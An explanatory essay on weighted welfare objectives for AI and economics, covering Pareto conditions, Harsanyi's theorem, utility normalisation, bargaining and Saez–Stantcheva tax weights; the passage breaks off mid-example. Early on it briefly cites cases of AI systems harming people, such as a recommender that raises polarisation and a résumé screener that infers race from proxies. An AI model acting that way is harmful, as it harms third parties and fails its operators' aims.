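# Weighted welfare objectives for AI and the Pareto principle

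## Weights, welfare functions and the Pareto principle

A weighted welfare objective scores an outcome by taking a number for how well off each person would be, multiplying it by a weight for that person, and adding up the results. Economists have long used such objectives to compare taxes and public projects, and some AI researchers now propose them as goals for systems whose decisions affect many people. The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that an option everyone prefers rank higher. This is about the mildest test one can set for an objective built from people's welfare. Many such objectives pass it, but some rank options against the preference of every person they count.

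An AI system that served one person and affected nobody else would need no rule for weighing different people's welfare. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on third parties. Social alignment also takes into account the welfare of everybody the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and keeps using it. The model does what its operator wants, so only social alignment fails. In another, a developer wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and deletes race from the training data, but the system infers race from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment because the system does not do what its operator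 wanted.

Social alignment can permit some harm to others. Korinek and Balwit allow that a system that displaces some jobs may be worth having if it creates enough value. To weigh gains to some people against losses to others, they use the social welfare function from economics, which assigns each outcome a number and ranks outcomes by it. They treat a complete ranking only as a benchmark, because people disagree too much for society to have one. In practice, they would ask an AI system to respect the part of the ranking on which people generally agree. Unanimity is the limiting case of general agreement, so an objective that overrides a unanimous preference fails even this modest version of social alignment.

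Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, go further and want welfare to be a core criterion in the design of learning algorithms. Their main formula is

welfare(π; w) = E[ w(x) · u(x, y; π) ]

Here π is the policy that settles who gets what, u is the utility of a person with features x and label y (the fact that the model tries to predict), w(x) is a weight that a planner chooses, and E is the average over the population. They argue that developers who have never thought about welfare already use a special case of this objective. Predictive accuracy is the average of a score that is 1 when the model is right about a person and 0 when it is wrong. Maximising it amounts to treating that score as the person's utility and giving everyone equal weight. If a school trains a model to pick students for extra help before a graduation exam, maximising accuracy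 leaves out how much each student would benefit from passing.

### Utility, and comparing it between people

Utility is a number that represents how well a person's life goes. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) use it for lifetime well-being from the person's own point of view. They warn that it need not match what the person prefers, since people can be altruistic, irrational or badly informed. Some writers state the Pareto principle in terms of preferences and others in terms of well-being. The two versions are equivalent as long as people prefer what is better for them.

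Utilities can be compared across people by difference or by level. Suppose a change moves Ann from 2 to 5 and Ben from 9 to 7. "Ann gains more than Ben loses" compares differences, while "Ann is worse off than Ben" compares levels. Adding utilities requires only comparisons of differences. The total rises from 11 to 12, and it still rises by 1 if someone adds 100 to all of Ann's numbers. A rule based only on the worst-off person's utility requires comparisons of levels. With the original numbers, the lowest utility rises from 2 to 5, so the change is good under this rule. With 100 added to Ann's numbers, the worst-off person is Ben, who falls from 9 to 7, so the same change is bad.

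The sum also has a weakness, because it is meaningful only if a unit of Ann's utility is the same size as a unit of Ben's. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 lowers the total from 92 to 75 and reverses the verdict. This multiplication has the same effect as giving Ben's utility a weight of 10, so nobody can judge whether a set of weights is fair without knowing the units.

The Pareto principle does not require comparing utilities between people. It depends only on whether each person is better or worse off by their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* recounts that economists who had given up on such comparisons turned to the principle for this reason, but found that it could not settle whether most policies were improvements, because most policies hurt someone.

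### Three Pareto conditions

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Economists distinguish three conditions that are easily confused. Each pair in the table gives Ann's utility and then Ben's.

| Condition | Requirement | Example | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, x ranks above y | (2, 8) must rank above (1, 1) | Average utility minus half the variance |
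| Strong Pareto | If x Pareto-dominates y, x ranks above y | (2, 6) must rank above (2, 4) | Utility of the worst-off person |
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between x and y, they tie | (3, 4) and (3, 4) must tie, however they came about | Total utility plus a bonus for a fair procedure |

The worst-off rule, or maximin, scores both (2, 6) and (2, 4) at 2. It therefore ranks them equally, which violates strong Pareto because Ben does better in the first and Ann does no worse. Maximin still satisfies weak Pareto, because the lowest utility rises whenever everyone gains. Its refinement, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the utility of the next-worst-off person, so it also satisfies strong Pareto.

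The variance rule has a more serious problem: it can produce a unanimity reversal even though it depends only on people's utilities. Rosenfeld and Xu list the rule in an appendix as a typical way to give priority to equality. It takes average utility and subtracts a constant, λ, times the variance. With λ = 0.5, the outcome (1, 1) has an average of 1 and a variance of 0, so it scores 1. The outcome (2, 8) has an average of 5 and a variance of 9, so it scores 0.5. The rule ranks (2, 8) lower, although both people prefer it.

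Such a rule is welfarist, meaning that it ranks outcomes only by how well off each person is in them. A welfarist function is usually written W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is the outcome and U₁ to Uₙ are the people's utilities in it. Blackorby and colleagues prove that if a method of ranking has to work for any utilities people might have, and ranks any two options without regard to how people fare in a third, then it satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if it is welfarist. Together, these three conditions prevent rights, procedures and desert from affecting the ranking except where they make someone's life go better. Blackorby and colleagues therefore want a broad notion of well-being that includes liberty and autonomy.

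### Where weights come from and what they multiply

The simplest weights are ones that somebody fixes in advance, say 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and never changes. Write wᵢ for person i's weight and W for the weighted total. Then for any two options x and y:

W(x) − W(y) = Σ wᵢ · [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]

If x dominates y and every weight is positive, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so W(x) > W(y).

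A sum with fixed positive weights cannot rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it, but if some weights are zero, the two can tie. With a weight of 1 on Ann and 0 on Ben, for example, (3, 4) and (3, 9) tie, which violates strong Pareto. Weak Pareto still holds as long as at least one weight is positive and none is negative.

Korinek and Balwit write in a footnote that a sum of utilities may lead to Pareto-dominated outcomes, citing a 2019 paper by Eckersley. This cannot happen for a fixed group of people, but something like it can happen when the choice also affects who exists. Two people with a utility of 10 each have a total of 20. If they each have 9 and a third person exists with 5, the total rises to 23, but the two people who exist either way are worse off.

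Weights can also come from the slope of a welfare function. Let W be the sum of the square roots of utilities. A small gain to a person at utility 1 then raises W by half the gain, and the same gain to a person at 9 raises it by a sixth, so the worse-off person's gain counts three times as much. This ratio follows from the square root rather than being chosen directly, and it shrinks as the worse-off person catches up. Since a square root always rises with utility, the function satisfies strong Pareto. The variance rule violates strong Pareto because its slope can be negative. At (2, 8) its slope is +2 for Ann and −1 for Ben, so any small further gain to Ben lowers the score.

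Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, replace the welfare function with generalised welfare weights, which someone chooses directly on ethical grounds. Each weight is the value society places on one more dollar of consumption for a given person, and it can depend on things that need not enter anyone's utility, such as taxes paid or family background. A small budget-neutral tax reform is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses.

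A fixed weight in a sum is a weight on levels because it multiplies a person's whole utility. Slopes and generalised welfare weights are weights on changes because they multiply small gains and losses. The two are equivalent as long as the weights stay fixed and the gains are in utility, but they can give different results when the weights vary. Suppose a person's weight is 3 while their utility is below 5 and 1 otherwise, and both Ann and Ben go from 4 to 6. With weights on levels, the score drops from 3·4 + 3·4 = 24 to 6 + 6 = 12 even though both people gain, which is a unanimity reversal. With weights on changes, each person's first unit of gain counts 3 and the second counts 1, so the total change is +8 and counts as an improvement.

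With positive weights on changes, a small reform from which everyone gains always counts as an improvement, but the resulting comparisons of policies can be inconsistent. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, explains this by analogy with gradients. The slopes of a hill at every point are enough to reconstruct the hill, except for its height above sea level. But invented slopes usually fit no hill, and a walk around a closed loop may be uphill all the way. Similarly, weights chosen directly can imply that one tax policy is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

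### What the proof takes for granted

The two-line proof assumes that the weights are the same in both options. The example of Ann and Ben moving from 4 to 6 shows how the Pareto principle can fail when they are not. Some rules with changing weights still satisfy strong Pareto, such as one that gives weight 3 to whoever is worse off and 1 to whoever is better off. Under this rule, the weights switch only when Ann and Ben are equally well off, and at that point the switch doesn't change the total.

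The proof also assumes that the objective depends only on people's utilities. If the objective adds a bonus of 3 to the sum of utilities when the procedure is fair, then (3, 4) reached by a fair procedure scores 10, while (4, 5) reached without one scores 9. The objective therefore ranks the first outcome higher, even though both people prefer the second.

Under uncertainty, a welfare rule can be applied ex ante, to people's expectations before the uncertainty resolves, or ex post, to the outcomes afterwards. Ann and Ben might be offered either a welfare level of 4 each for certain or a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it if they go by expected utility. A maximin rule applied ex post selects the certain option, because the toss always leaves someone at 0. Weighted sums avoid this conflict with people's preferences, and under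 Harsanyi's aggregation theorem they are the only rules open to a planner who maximises expected welfare and respects people's preferences about risk. The theorem depends on everyone holding the same probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it becomes an impossibility theorem if people disagree about the facts.

Utilities can also be hard to obtain. Often only people's rankings of the options are available, without the strength of their preferences, and Arrow's theorem rules out any general method of combining rankings that meets weak Pareto and two other modest conditions. AI developers mostly work with even less information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot on people's judgements, they collect comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a learned function that scores the system's outputs. Shapira, Xiong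 and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, object that a single reward model compresses many people's differing judgements into one majoritarian compromise. The proof also covers only the true weighted sum of utilities. An estimate from a limited sample of comparisons can mistakenly score a dominated answer higher than the one that dominates it.

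## Fixed weights on everyone's utility

A sum of utilities with fixed positive weights never ranks an option above one that dominates it. In 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued that an AI acting for humanity should maximise such a sum, because any other objective could lead to a choice that is bad for everyone. The contributor proposed putting each person's utility on some common scale and adding them up. The proposal rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

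### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about prospects, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks prospects by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up.
2. Society, or the AI that acts for it, ranks prospects by the expected value of some function W and uses the same probabilities as everyone else.
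3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant:

W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

A ranking of prospects follows expected utility exactly when it meets four conditions, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out. The ranking must be complete, so that any two prospects are comparable, and it must be transitive. It must be continuous: if x is better than y and y is better than z, a high enough chance of x, with z otherwise, is still better than y, and a low enough chance is worse. It must also satisfy independence: if x is better than y, a coin toss between x and z is better than a coin toss between y and z.

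The utilities come from people's choices under risk. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with 60% probability and a coconut otherwise. If a coconut has utility 0 and a banana has utility 1, an apple has utility 0.6. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof runs roughly as follows. Ben also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and a strawberry has utility 0.3 for him. Compare two tosses of a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry in both. They are each indifferent, so society must be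 too. Writing Ann's fruit first and cancelling the halves:

W(apple, strawberry) + W(coconut, coconut) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry)

If two coconuts score 0, the score for an apple and a strawberry is Ann's part plus Ben's part. The size of each part follows from the utilities. With Ben on a coconut either way, an apple for Ann is as good as a 60% chance of a banana for her, so W(apple, coconut) = 0.6 · W(banana, coconut). Call W(banana, coconut) Ann's weight, a, and W(coconut, banana) Ben's weight, b. Then:

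W(apple, strawberry) = 0.6a + 0.3b

The argument assumes that every combination of fruit is possible. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption, which he did not state until 1992. Other proofs do not use this assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking. The argument also assumes that Ann and Ben agree that the coin is fair.

### Which Pareto condition gives positive weights

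This proof does not show that the weights are positive. The rule W = −u_Ann − u_Ben satisfies all three premises, since it ranks two prospects equally whenever Ann and Ben are both indifferent, yet it reverses every preference they share. One LessWrong reader asked whether the weights must be positive. Mongin (1994) shows in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that the answer depends on which Pareto condition society meets.

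| Condition | Weights | A rule it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Any sign | −u_Ann − u_Ben |
| If nobody prefers y to x, x ranks at least as high as y | Zero or positive | u_Ann alone |
| Strong Pareto | Positive | u_Ann + 0.001 · u_Ben |

The signs of the weights are unambiguous only if no person's utility is a combination of other people's. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give an example in which a third person's utility is always 2u₁ + 2u₂. The weights (1, 1, 0.5) and (4, 4, −1) then produce identical scores. The negative weight harms nobody, because the third person's utility rises whenever the score does.

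The LessWrong author started from weak Pareto and assumed that everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way. Together these imply Pareto indifference. To see why, suppose everyone is indifferent between x and y, but the AI scores x one point higher, perhaps because x is sure to leave people equal. Suppose also that everyone prefers C to D, and the AI scores C at 10 and D at 0. Everyone then prefers a 99% chance of y and a 1% chance of C to a 99% chance of x and a 1% chance of D, since x and y are equally good for them and C is better than D. The AI scores the second prospect 0.89 higher, because the 0.99 it gains from x outweighs the 0.1 it loses by giving up C. This is a unanimity reversal, and the author used the same reasoning against adding any separate term for equality to the sum.

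The extra premise is necessary. Suppose Ann wants outcome 1, Ben wants to avoid it, and neither cares whether outcome 2 or 3 happens instead. They never both strictly prefer one outcome to another, so weak Pareto places no limit on society's ranking. Society could rank outcome 3 above outcome 2, even though every weighted sum of their utilities ranks the two equally.

Another reader objected that the mere possibility of a bad result is not a decisive reason to reject an objective, because one would also have to know how likely the result was and how bad it would be. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, has since answered the question of how bad. Suppose that whenever nobody prefers y to x, society scores x at most ε below y. Then some weighted sum with no negative weights is always within ε/2 of society's scores. In the example of the three outcomes, suppose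 society scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. Ann and Ben are indifferent between the last two, so society departs from their shared judgement by 0.1. A weighted sum that scores the outcomes 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 is always within 0.05 of society's scores. If society scored them 0, 0 and 1 instead, the departure would be as large as the whole range of its scores, and no weighted sum would be a useful approximation.

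This supports the LessWrong argument, because an objective far from every weighted sum must override people's shared judgement by a large margin in at least one choice. It does not show how often an AI would face such a choice.

### What the sum measures

The theorem does not determine how much each person should count. The weights mean nothing until someone fixes the units of utility, and people's preferences cannot fix those units. In Narens and Skyrms's example, Adam and Eve are deciding which of them should do the washing. Even if they know each other's preferences perfectly, they have no common unit for comparing Eve's gain with Adam's loss.

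Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how comparisons of welfare levels would settle the matter. Assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. With the weights absorbed into the utilities, Ann at level w and Ben at level v must then score the same as Ann at v and Ben at w:

u_Ann(w) + u_Ben(v) = u_Ann(v) + u_Ben(w)

This means that the gap between Ben's utility and Ann's is the same at every level. Their scales therefore differ only by a constant, which does not affect any comparison, and everyone counts equally. But the assumption requires us to know when Ann and Ben are equally well off, which we cannot learn from their preferences alone.

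The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the deeper objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how people choose between risky prospects, need not measure welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. If Ann and Ben each have 5 units of welfare, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the total is about 3.2. The sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, although total welfare is 10 in both. An AI that maximised this sum would give priority to the worse off, which is a different moral view from utilitarianism. Weymark added that even the use of a sum is a matter of convention. The same preferences can be described by e^u instead of u, and multiplying people's numbers then gives the same ranking of outcomes as adding them did before.

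Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by starting from a utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, measured independently of risk. They assume only that each person prefers outcomes with more welfare for themselves, so utility might still be a curved function of welfare, such as its square root. Their key assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to risky prospects while satisfying expected utility and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of utilities, and on riskless outcomes it must also follow total welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's interests are diverse enough, both can be true only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

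The square-root example shows why a curve is impossible. The utilitarian ranks (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) equally by welfare. A weighted sum of square roots ties the first two only if the weights are equal, and it then ranks (5, 5) higher. So the required extension doesn't exist if people are risk-averse about their own welfare in this way. Someone who thinks such risk aversion is reasonable can reject the key assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin think Harsanyi could not consistently do so, and they take more seriously the doubts about whether society should obey expected utility or the Pareto principle under risk. They also concede that their result lets the weights differ between people, while classical utilitarianism requires them to be equal.

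A more direct defence is to assume that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it offers more expected welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that a gamble with even chances of doubling a person's welfare or reducing it to zero would then be as good for that person as no gamble, which is hard to believe. They also describe a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, who discusses this dispute in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2016). She suggests that there may be no fact about how large one difference in welfare is compared with another. People could then define the size of these differences by choices under risk, which would make the sum of utilities a sum of welfare by definition.

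This dispute has no bearing on unanimity. A sum with positive weights respects shared preferences whether or not its numbers measure welfare.

### Choosing a common scale

An AI that maximised a sum would still need weights. In a survey from 2020, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski compares several ways to choose them. One of the simplest is range normalisation, which rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. This is equivalent to giving each person a weight of one over their range of utilities. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan, according to *Fair Utilitarianism*.

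The weights now depend on the options available. Suppose option X gives Ann a utility of 2 and Ben 1, while option Y gives Ann 1 and Ben 3. If these are the only options, Ann's range is 1 and Ben's is 2, and both options score 2.5. Adding a third option can break the tie in either direction, depending on what that option is.

| Third option | Ann's range | Ben's range | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of third option |
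|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| (2, −7) | 1 | 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The rule selects Y when the third option is (0, 1) but X when it is (2, −7), because Ben's very low utility from (2, −7) widens his range and so reduces his weight. On both menus, X dominates the third option and neither X nor Y dominates the other, so the selected option is not dominated. This holds on every menu because all the weights are always positive. The fault is that the ranking of X and Y depends on an option nobody would choose, even though nobody's utility from X or Y has changed.

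Mongin proves that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a method satisfies strong Pareto, compares two options using only people's utilities for those two, and gives the same result however each person's utilities are rescaled. Then there is a dictator, a person whose strict preferences society always follows. Range normalisation has no dictator and is unaffected by rescaling, so it must use information about options other than the two being compared. Fixed weights avoid the dilemma because rescaling a person's utilities can change the result, but someone must then supply comparable units from outside people's preferences. One could also measure each range over a fixed list of conceivable outcomes, so that the ranking of X and Y would not reverse when the available options change. But then a person with intense feelings about something no available option affects would count for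 less in every real decision.

Demski's main worry about range normalisation is that people will misreport their utilities. Suppose Ann's utilities for three options are 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are 0.5, 1 and 0. The totals are 1.5, 1.6 and 0, so the second option wins. If Ann reports 0 for the second option, its total drops to 1 and her favourite wins. In the extreme, people report 1 for everything above some threshold and 0 for everything below it. Two options that everyone scores 1 then tie, even if everyone prefers one to the other, and the AI can choose the worse one.

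Variance normalisation discourages exaggeration by rescaling each person's utility so that its variance across the possible outcomes is 1. If someone pushes their reports to the extremes, the variance increases, so the rescaling shrinks all of that person's utility differences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends variance normalisation as the method that most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. Demski explains that it removes the incentive to misreport only if people agree on how probable the outcomes are, and he cites the voting theorist Jameson Quinn, who warned him that this is far from true in practice. Variance normalisation also doesn't prevent the flip between X and Y. If the three options on each menu are equally likely, it too selects Y when (0, 1) is present and X when (2, −7) is.

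Other methods set the unit by what people would give up. With the mean-difference method, for example, the unit is the average amount of utility a person would give up to move from the worse to the better of two randomly drawn outcomes. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets several normalisations this way. But the amount of utility one person would give up doesn't show how much it is worth to another, so the choice of method remains a judgement about fairness.

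Equal weights can also count some people's interests more than others' when people care about each other. In Demski's example, Sandy's utility includes 0.4 times Dennis's utility and minus 0.2 times Bob's. If nobody else cares about other people, adding everyone's utilities with equal weights counts Dennis's own interests 1.4 times and Bob's 0.8 times. If Dennis also cares about Sandy, each of their utilities depends on the other, so one has to solve for both together.

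If society maximises expected utility, an observer cannot infer the weights from its past decisions, because a larger weight on someone's utility has the same effect as a larger unit of that utility. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that the inference often becomes possible when society departs from expected utility. The clearest case is a rule that considers only the worst-off person. If society follows this rule and stops responding to Ann's gains when she reaches 4 on her scale while Ben is at 40 on his, it must be treating those two levels as equal. Mononen proves a similar result for rules that evaluate each option using the weights, within some range, that make it look worst. An observer can use these results to identify the comparisons society makes, but not to determine whether they are correct.

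### Compromises and parliaments

Fixed weights also rule out some compromises. Suppose an AI must choose from three options that give Ann and Ben utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the other options dominates (4, 4). With weights a for Ann and b for Ben, the scores are 10a, 10b and 4a + 4b. The larger of the first two is at least 5a + 5b, so (4, 4) never scores highest with positive weights. Avoiding dominated options is therefore a weaker requirement than maximising a weighted sum when the AI chooses from a short list.

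The two requirements differ less if the AI can randomise. As before, both people prefer a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to (4, 4). Diffractor describes the general result in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*. When every lottery between options is available, the possible pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Any undominated point of this set maximises some weighted sum, although one of the weights may have to be zero. For example, if the undominated points form a quarter of a circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), only a zero weight on Ben selects (1, 0). This is because Ann loses 0.005 in a move from there to (0.995, 0.1), while Ben gains about 20 times as much, and the ratio of his gain to her loss grows without limit as the move gets smaller.

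A LessWrong commenter raised a case in which randomising matters more. One agent wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants the same for staples, and each gets utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without an AI they would fight, each with a 30% chance of winning. It seems reasonable to require that the AI leave neither agent worse off than the fight would, and a coin toss would meet this requirement by giving each an expected utility of 0.5. But an AI maximising a sum with unequal weights would give the whole universe to the agent with the larger weight. With equal weights, the coin toss scores no higher than giving everything to either agent. Another commenter replied that the requirement is unreasonable, because it would protect a kidnapper from losing his captive.

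In parliamentary models, imagined delegates for each person, or for each moral theory, bargain over what to do. The commenter also asked whether a parliament's decisions amount to maximising a weighted sum and, if not, which premise of the theorem they violate.

The Nash bargaining solution, which Demski also covers, is one way to make the question precise. It selects the option with the largest product of people's gains over what they would get if bargaining failed. Rescaling anyone's utility does not change its choice. Suppose failure leaves Ann and Ben with 0 each, and they have to divide control over two questions, with lotteries allowed:

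- On the first question, the options are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The Nash solution is an even lottery, worth (5, 5).
- On the second question, the options are (10, 0) and (0, 2). The solution is again an even lottery, now worth (5, 1).

The even lottery on the first question has a product of 25, while both of its possible outcomes have a product of 0. An expected utility ranking can't put a lottery above all of its possible outcomes, so this parliament violates the theorem's second premise.

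If the parliament's delegates bargain over each question separately, the result can be worse for both Ann and Ben than another available agreement. Suppose only one of the two questions will come up, and each is equally likely. Before they know which, Ann and Ben expect an average of (5, 3) from the parliament. They could instead agree to give Ben his way on the first question with 90% probability, which is worth (1, 9), and to give Ann her way on the second, which is worth (10, 0). This averages (5.5, 4.5), which both prefer. The parliament doesn't reach this agreement because its implied weights change between questions. It weights Ann's and Ben's units of utility equally on the first question but counts Ben's five times as much on the second.

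Delegates who bargain once over the whole plan do better. The Nash solution then decides the first question as Ben prefers and the second as Ann prefers, for an average of (5, 5). Fixed weights of 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben lead to the same decisions. So delegates can choose the weights by bargaining if they settle everything in one bargain and keep to it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* accordingly classes the Nash solution as a collective normalisation, meaning that the scale for each person's utility depends on everyone else's.

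### People who cannot rank every option

Several readers on LessWrong pointed out that real people do not satisfy the axioms of expected utility. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and dispute that preferences adequately represent human values. If they are right, an AI could respect every unanimous preference and still miss much of what people care about.

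Completeness is among the less realistic axioms, since people often cannot say which of two options they prefer. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend the theorem to such people. They give each person a set of utility functions instead of one, and a person ranks x at least as high as y only if every function in the set assigns x at least as much utility as y. Society has its own set and ranks options the same way.

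Suppose Ann prefers policy A to policy B, scoring them 1 and 0. Ben can't rank them, because one of his utility functions scores the policies 2 and 1 while another scores them 0 and 1. The usual Pareto principle doesn't apply, since Ben does not rank A at least as high as B. Society could keep only Ben's second function, give it twice Ann's weight, and rank B above A by 2 to 1, even though neither Ann nor Ben considers B at least as good as A.

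Kurata and Nakamura therefore propose a further condition: if nobody ranks B at least as high as A, society must not do so either. They prove that, if everyone's functions all rank some pair of outcomes the same way, this condition holds exactly when, for every way of picking one utility function from each person's set, society's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked. In the example, society's set must contain a weighted sum of Ann's function and Ben's first function, and this sum ranks A higher. Society may then prefer A or leave the two policies unranked, but it cannot prefer B. If it leaves them unranked, an AI that has to choose between them needs a further rule.

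## Weights chosen without a welfare function: the tax proposal of Saez and Stantcheva

Fixed weights stay the same whatever happens to a person, but many views about fair taxation need weights that change. A libertarian may think that someone who has already paid a lot of tax has a stronger claim to the next tax cut. A campaigner against poverty may care about a family's gains only until the family is out of poverty. Saez and Stantcheva proposed generalised welfare weights for views like these in a 2016 paper in the *American Economic Review*.

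### The test for a small reform

Write gᵢ for person i's weight under the current tax system. Write ΔTᵢ for the amount a reform would add to the person's tax bill if their income stayed the same. A small reform that leaves total revenue unchanged is desirable if

Σ gᵢ · ΔTᵢ < 0

Suppose Ann has paid $30,000 in tax and Ben $5,000, and a reform would cut Ann's tax by $1 and raise Ben's by $1. Let each person's weight be 1 plus the tax they have paid divided by $100,000. Ann's weight is then 1.3 and Ben's is 1.05, so the weighted sum of the tax changes is −0.25 and the reform is desirable. Now suppose instead that only people below the poverty line count, and that Ben is below it but Ann is not. Ann's weight is then 0 and Ben's is 1, so the sum is +1 and the reform is undesirable.

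The formula ignores changes in how much people work when taxes change. The envelope theorem justifies this. Suppose that, for a worker, the effort of earning an income of z is as bad as losing z²/2 in money. If the tax rate on each extra unit of income is b, she keeps 1 − b of it, and she works until the effort of earning more would outweigh what she keeps, which happens at an income of 1 − b. When the rate rises from 20% to 21%, her income falls from 0.80 to 0.79. The extra tax on her old income would be 0.008, and her actual loss of utility is 0.00795. The two are almost equal because the income she gives up was worth barely more to her, after tax, than the effort of earning it. However, revenue rises by only 0.0059 because she earns less, so the planner still needs to know how people respond to tell which reforms leave revenue unchanged.

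A tax system is optimal on this approach if no small revenue-neutral reform is desirable. Saez and Stantcheva derive from this condition a formula for the marginal tax rate at each income z:

T′(z) = (1 − Ḡ(z)) / (1 − Ḡ(z) + α(z) · e(z))

Ḡ(z) is the average weight of people who earn at least z, divided by the average weight of everyone. The other two terms are facts about the economy. The elasticity e(z) measures how strongly earnings respond to the share of extra income that people keep, and α(z) is larger when few people earn more than z compared with the number who earn about z. If α is 2, e is 0.25 and Ḡ is 0.5, the rate is 50%. If a planner gives more weight to people who have paid a lot of tax, which raises Ḡ to 0.8, the rate falls to 29%.

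Economists already used this formula with weights derived from a welfare function. Saez and Stantcheva keep the formula and substitute their own weights, which seems to separate the ethics of taxation neatly from the facts. Their examples cover a wide range of views.

| Kind of weight | What determines a person's weight |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | How much utility the person gets from one more dollar |
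| Libertarian | Tax paid: the more a person has paid, the larger the weight |
| Libertarian–utilitarian mix | Both of the above |
| Poverty alleviation | 1 if the person's consumption is below the poverty line, 0 otherwise |
| Counterfactual | How much the person works compared with how much they would work without taxes |
| Equality of opportunity | The person's rank in the income distribution, given their background |

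### Why an optimum is efficient

The proposal appears to satisfy the Pareto principle, since Saez and Stantcheva show that a locally optimal tax system is locally Pareto efficient. This means that no nearby system raising the same revenue would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

The proof uses the argument for fixed weights. It holds each person's weight at its value under the current tax system and scores every nearby system by the weighted sum of people's utilities in dollars. The current system is locally optimal if no nearby system with the same revenue scores higher. If the weights are all positive, any system that dominated the current one would score higher, so no nearby system with the same revenue dominates a locally optimal one. Poverty weights don't guarantee this, because people above the poverty line have a weight of 0.

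Sher asks why this kind of optimality should matter. The weights depend on the tax system, so each system has its own weighted sum, with the weights held fixed. An optimal system is best by its own weights, and a different system might be best by different weights. The utilitarian optimum also has this property, but nobody recommends it for that reason. Utilitarians recommend it because it maximises total utility, which they have independent reasons to care about.

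Efficiency at the optimum also doesn't determine what happens before a planner reaches it. A planner who starts elsewhere has to make a series of reforms, and the weights may change after each one.

### From small reforms to a ranking of tax systems

Sher's critique, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2024, concerns such series. It starts from two principles about a smooth path of tax systems, such as a gradual rise in the top rate from 40% to 50%:

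- If every small step along the path is desirable, the end is better than the start.
- If every small step is neutral, the end and the start are equally good.

Utilitarians can derive both principles, because total utility cannot rise at every step and end up lower, but with generalised weights the principles must be assumed. Sher defends them by pointing out that Saez and Stantcheva's own test is also a condition that utilitarians can derive and that the proposal adopts by analogy, with generalised weights in place of utilitarian ones.

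The two principles imply a limited form of the Pareto principle, which Sher calls Pareto along paths. If everyone becomes better off at every point of a path, the end ranks above the start for any positive weights. If everyone is indifferent all along the path, the end and the start rank equally. Pareto along paths is weaker than weak Pareto, which also applies when everyone prefers the end to the start but some people become worse off along part of the path.

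### A cycle among three regions

An example in Sher's 2021 draft shows how the ranking can form a cycle. A country has three regions, East, Interior and West, each with a third of the population. Nobody can move, and everyone has the effort cost of z²/2 from the earlier example. The weights are libertarian, so a person's weight depends only on the tax they pay and rises with it. The government can tax each region differently.

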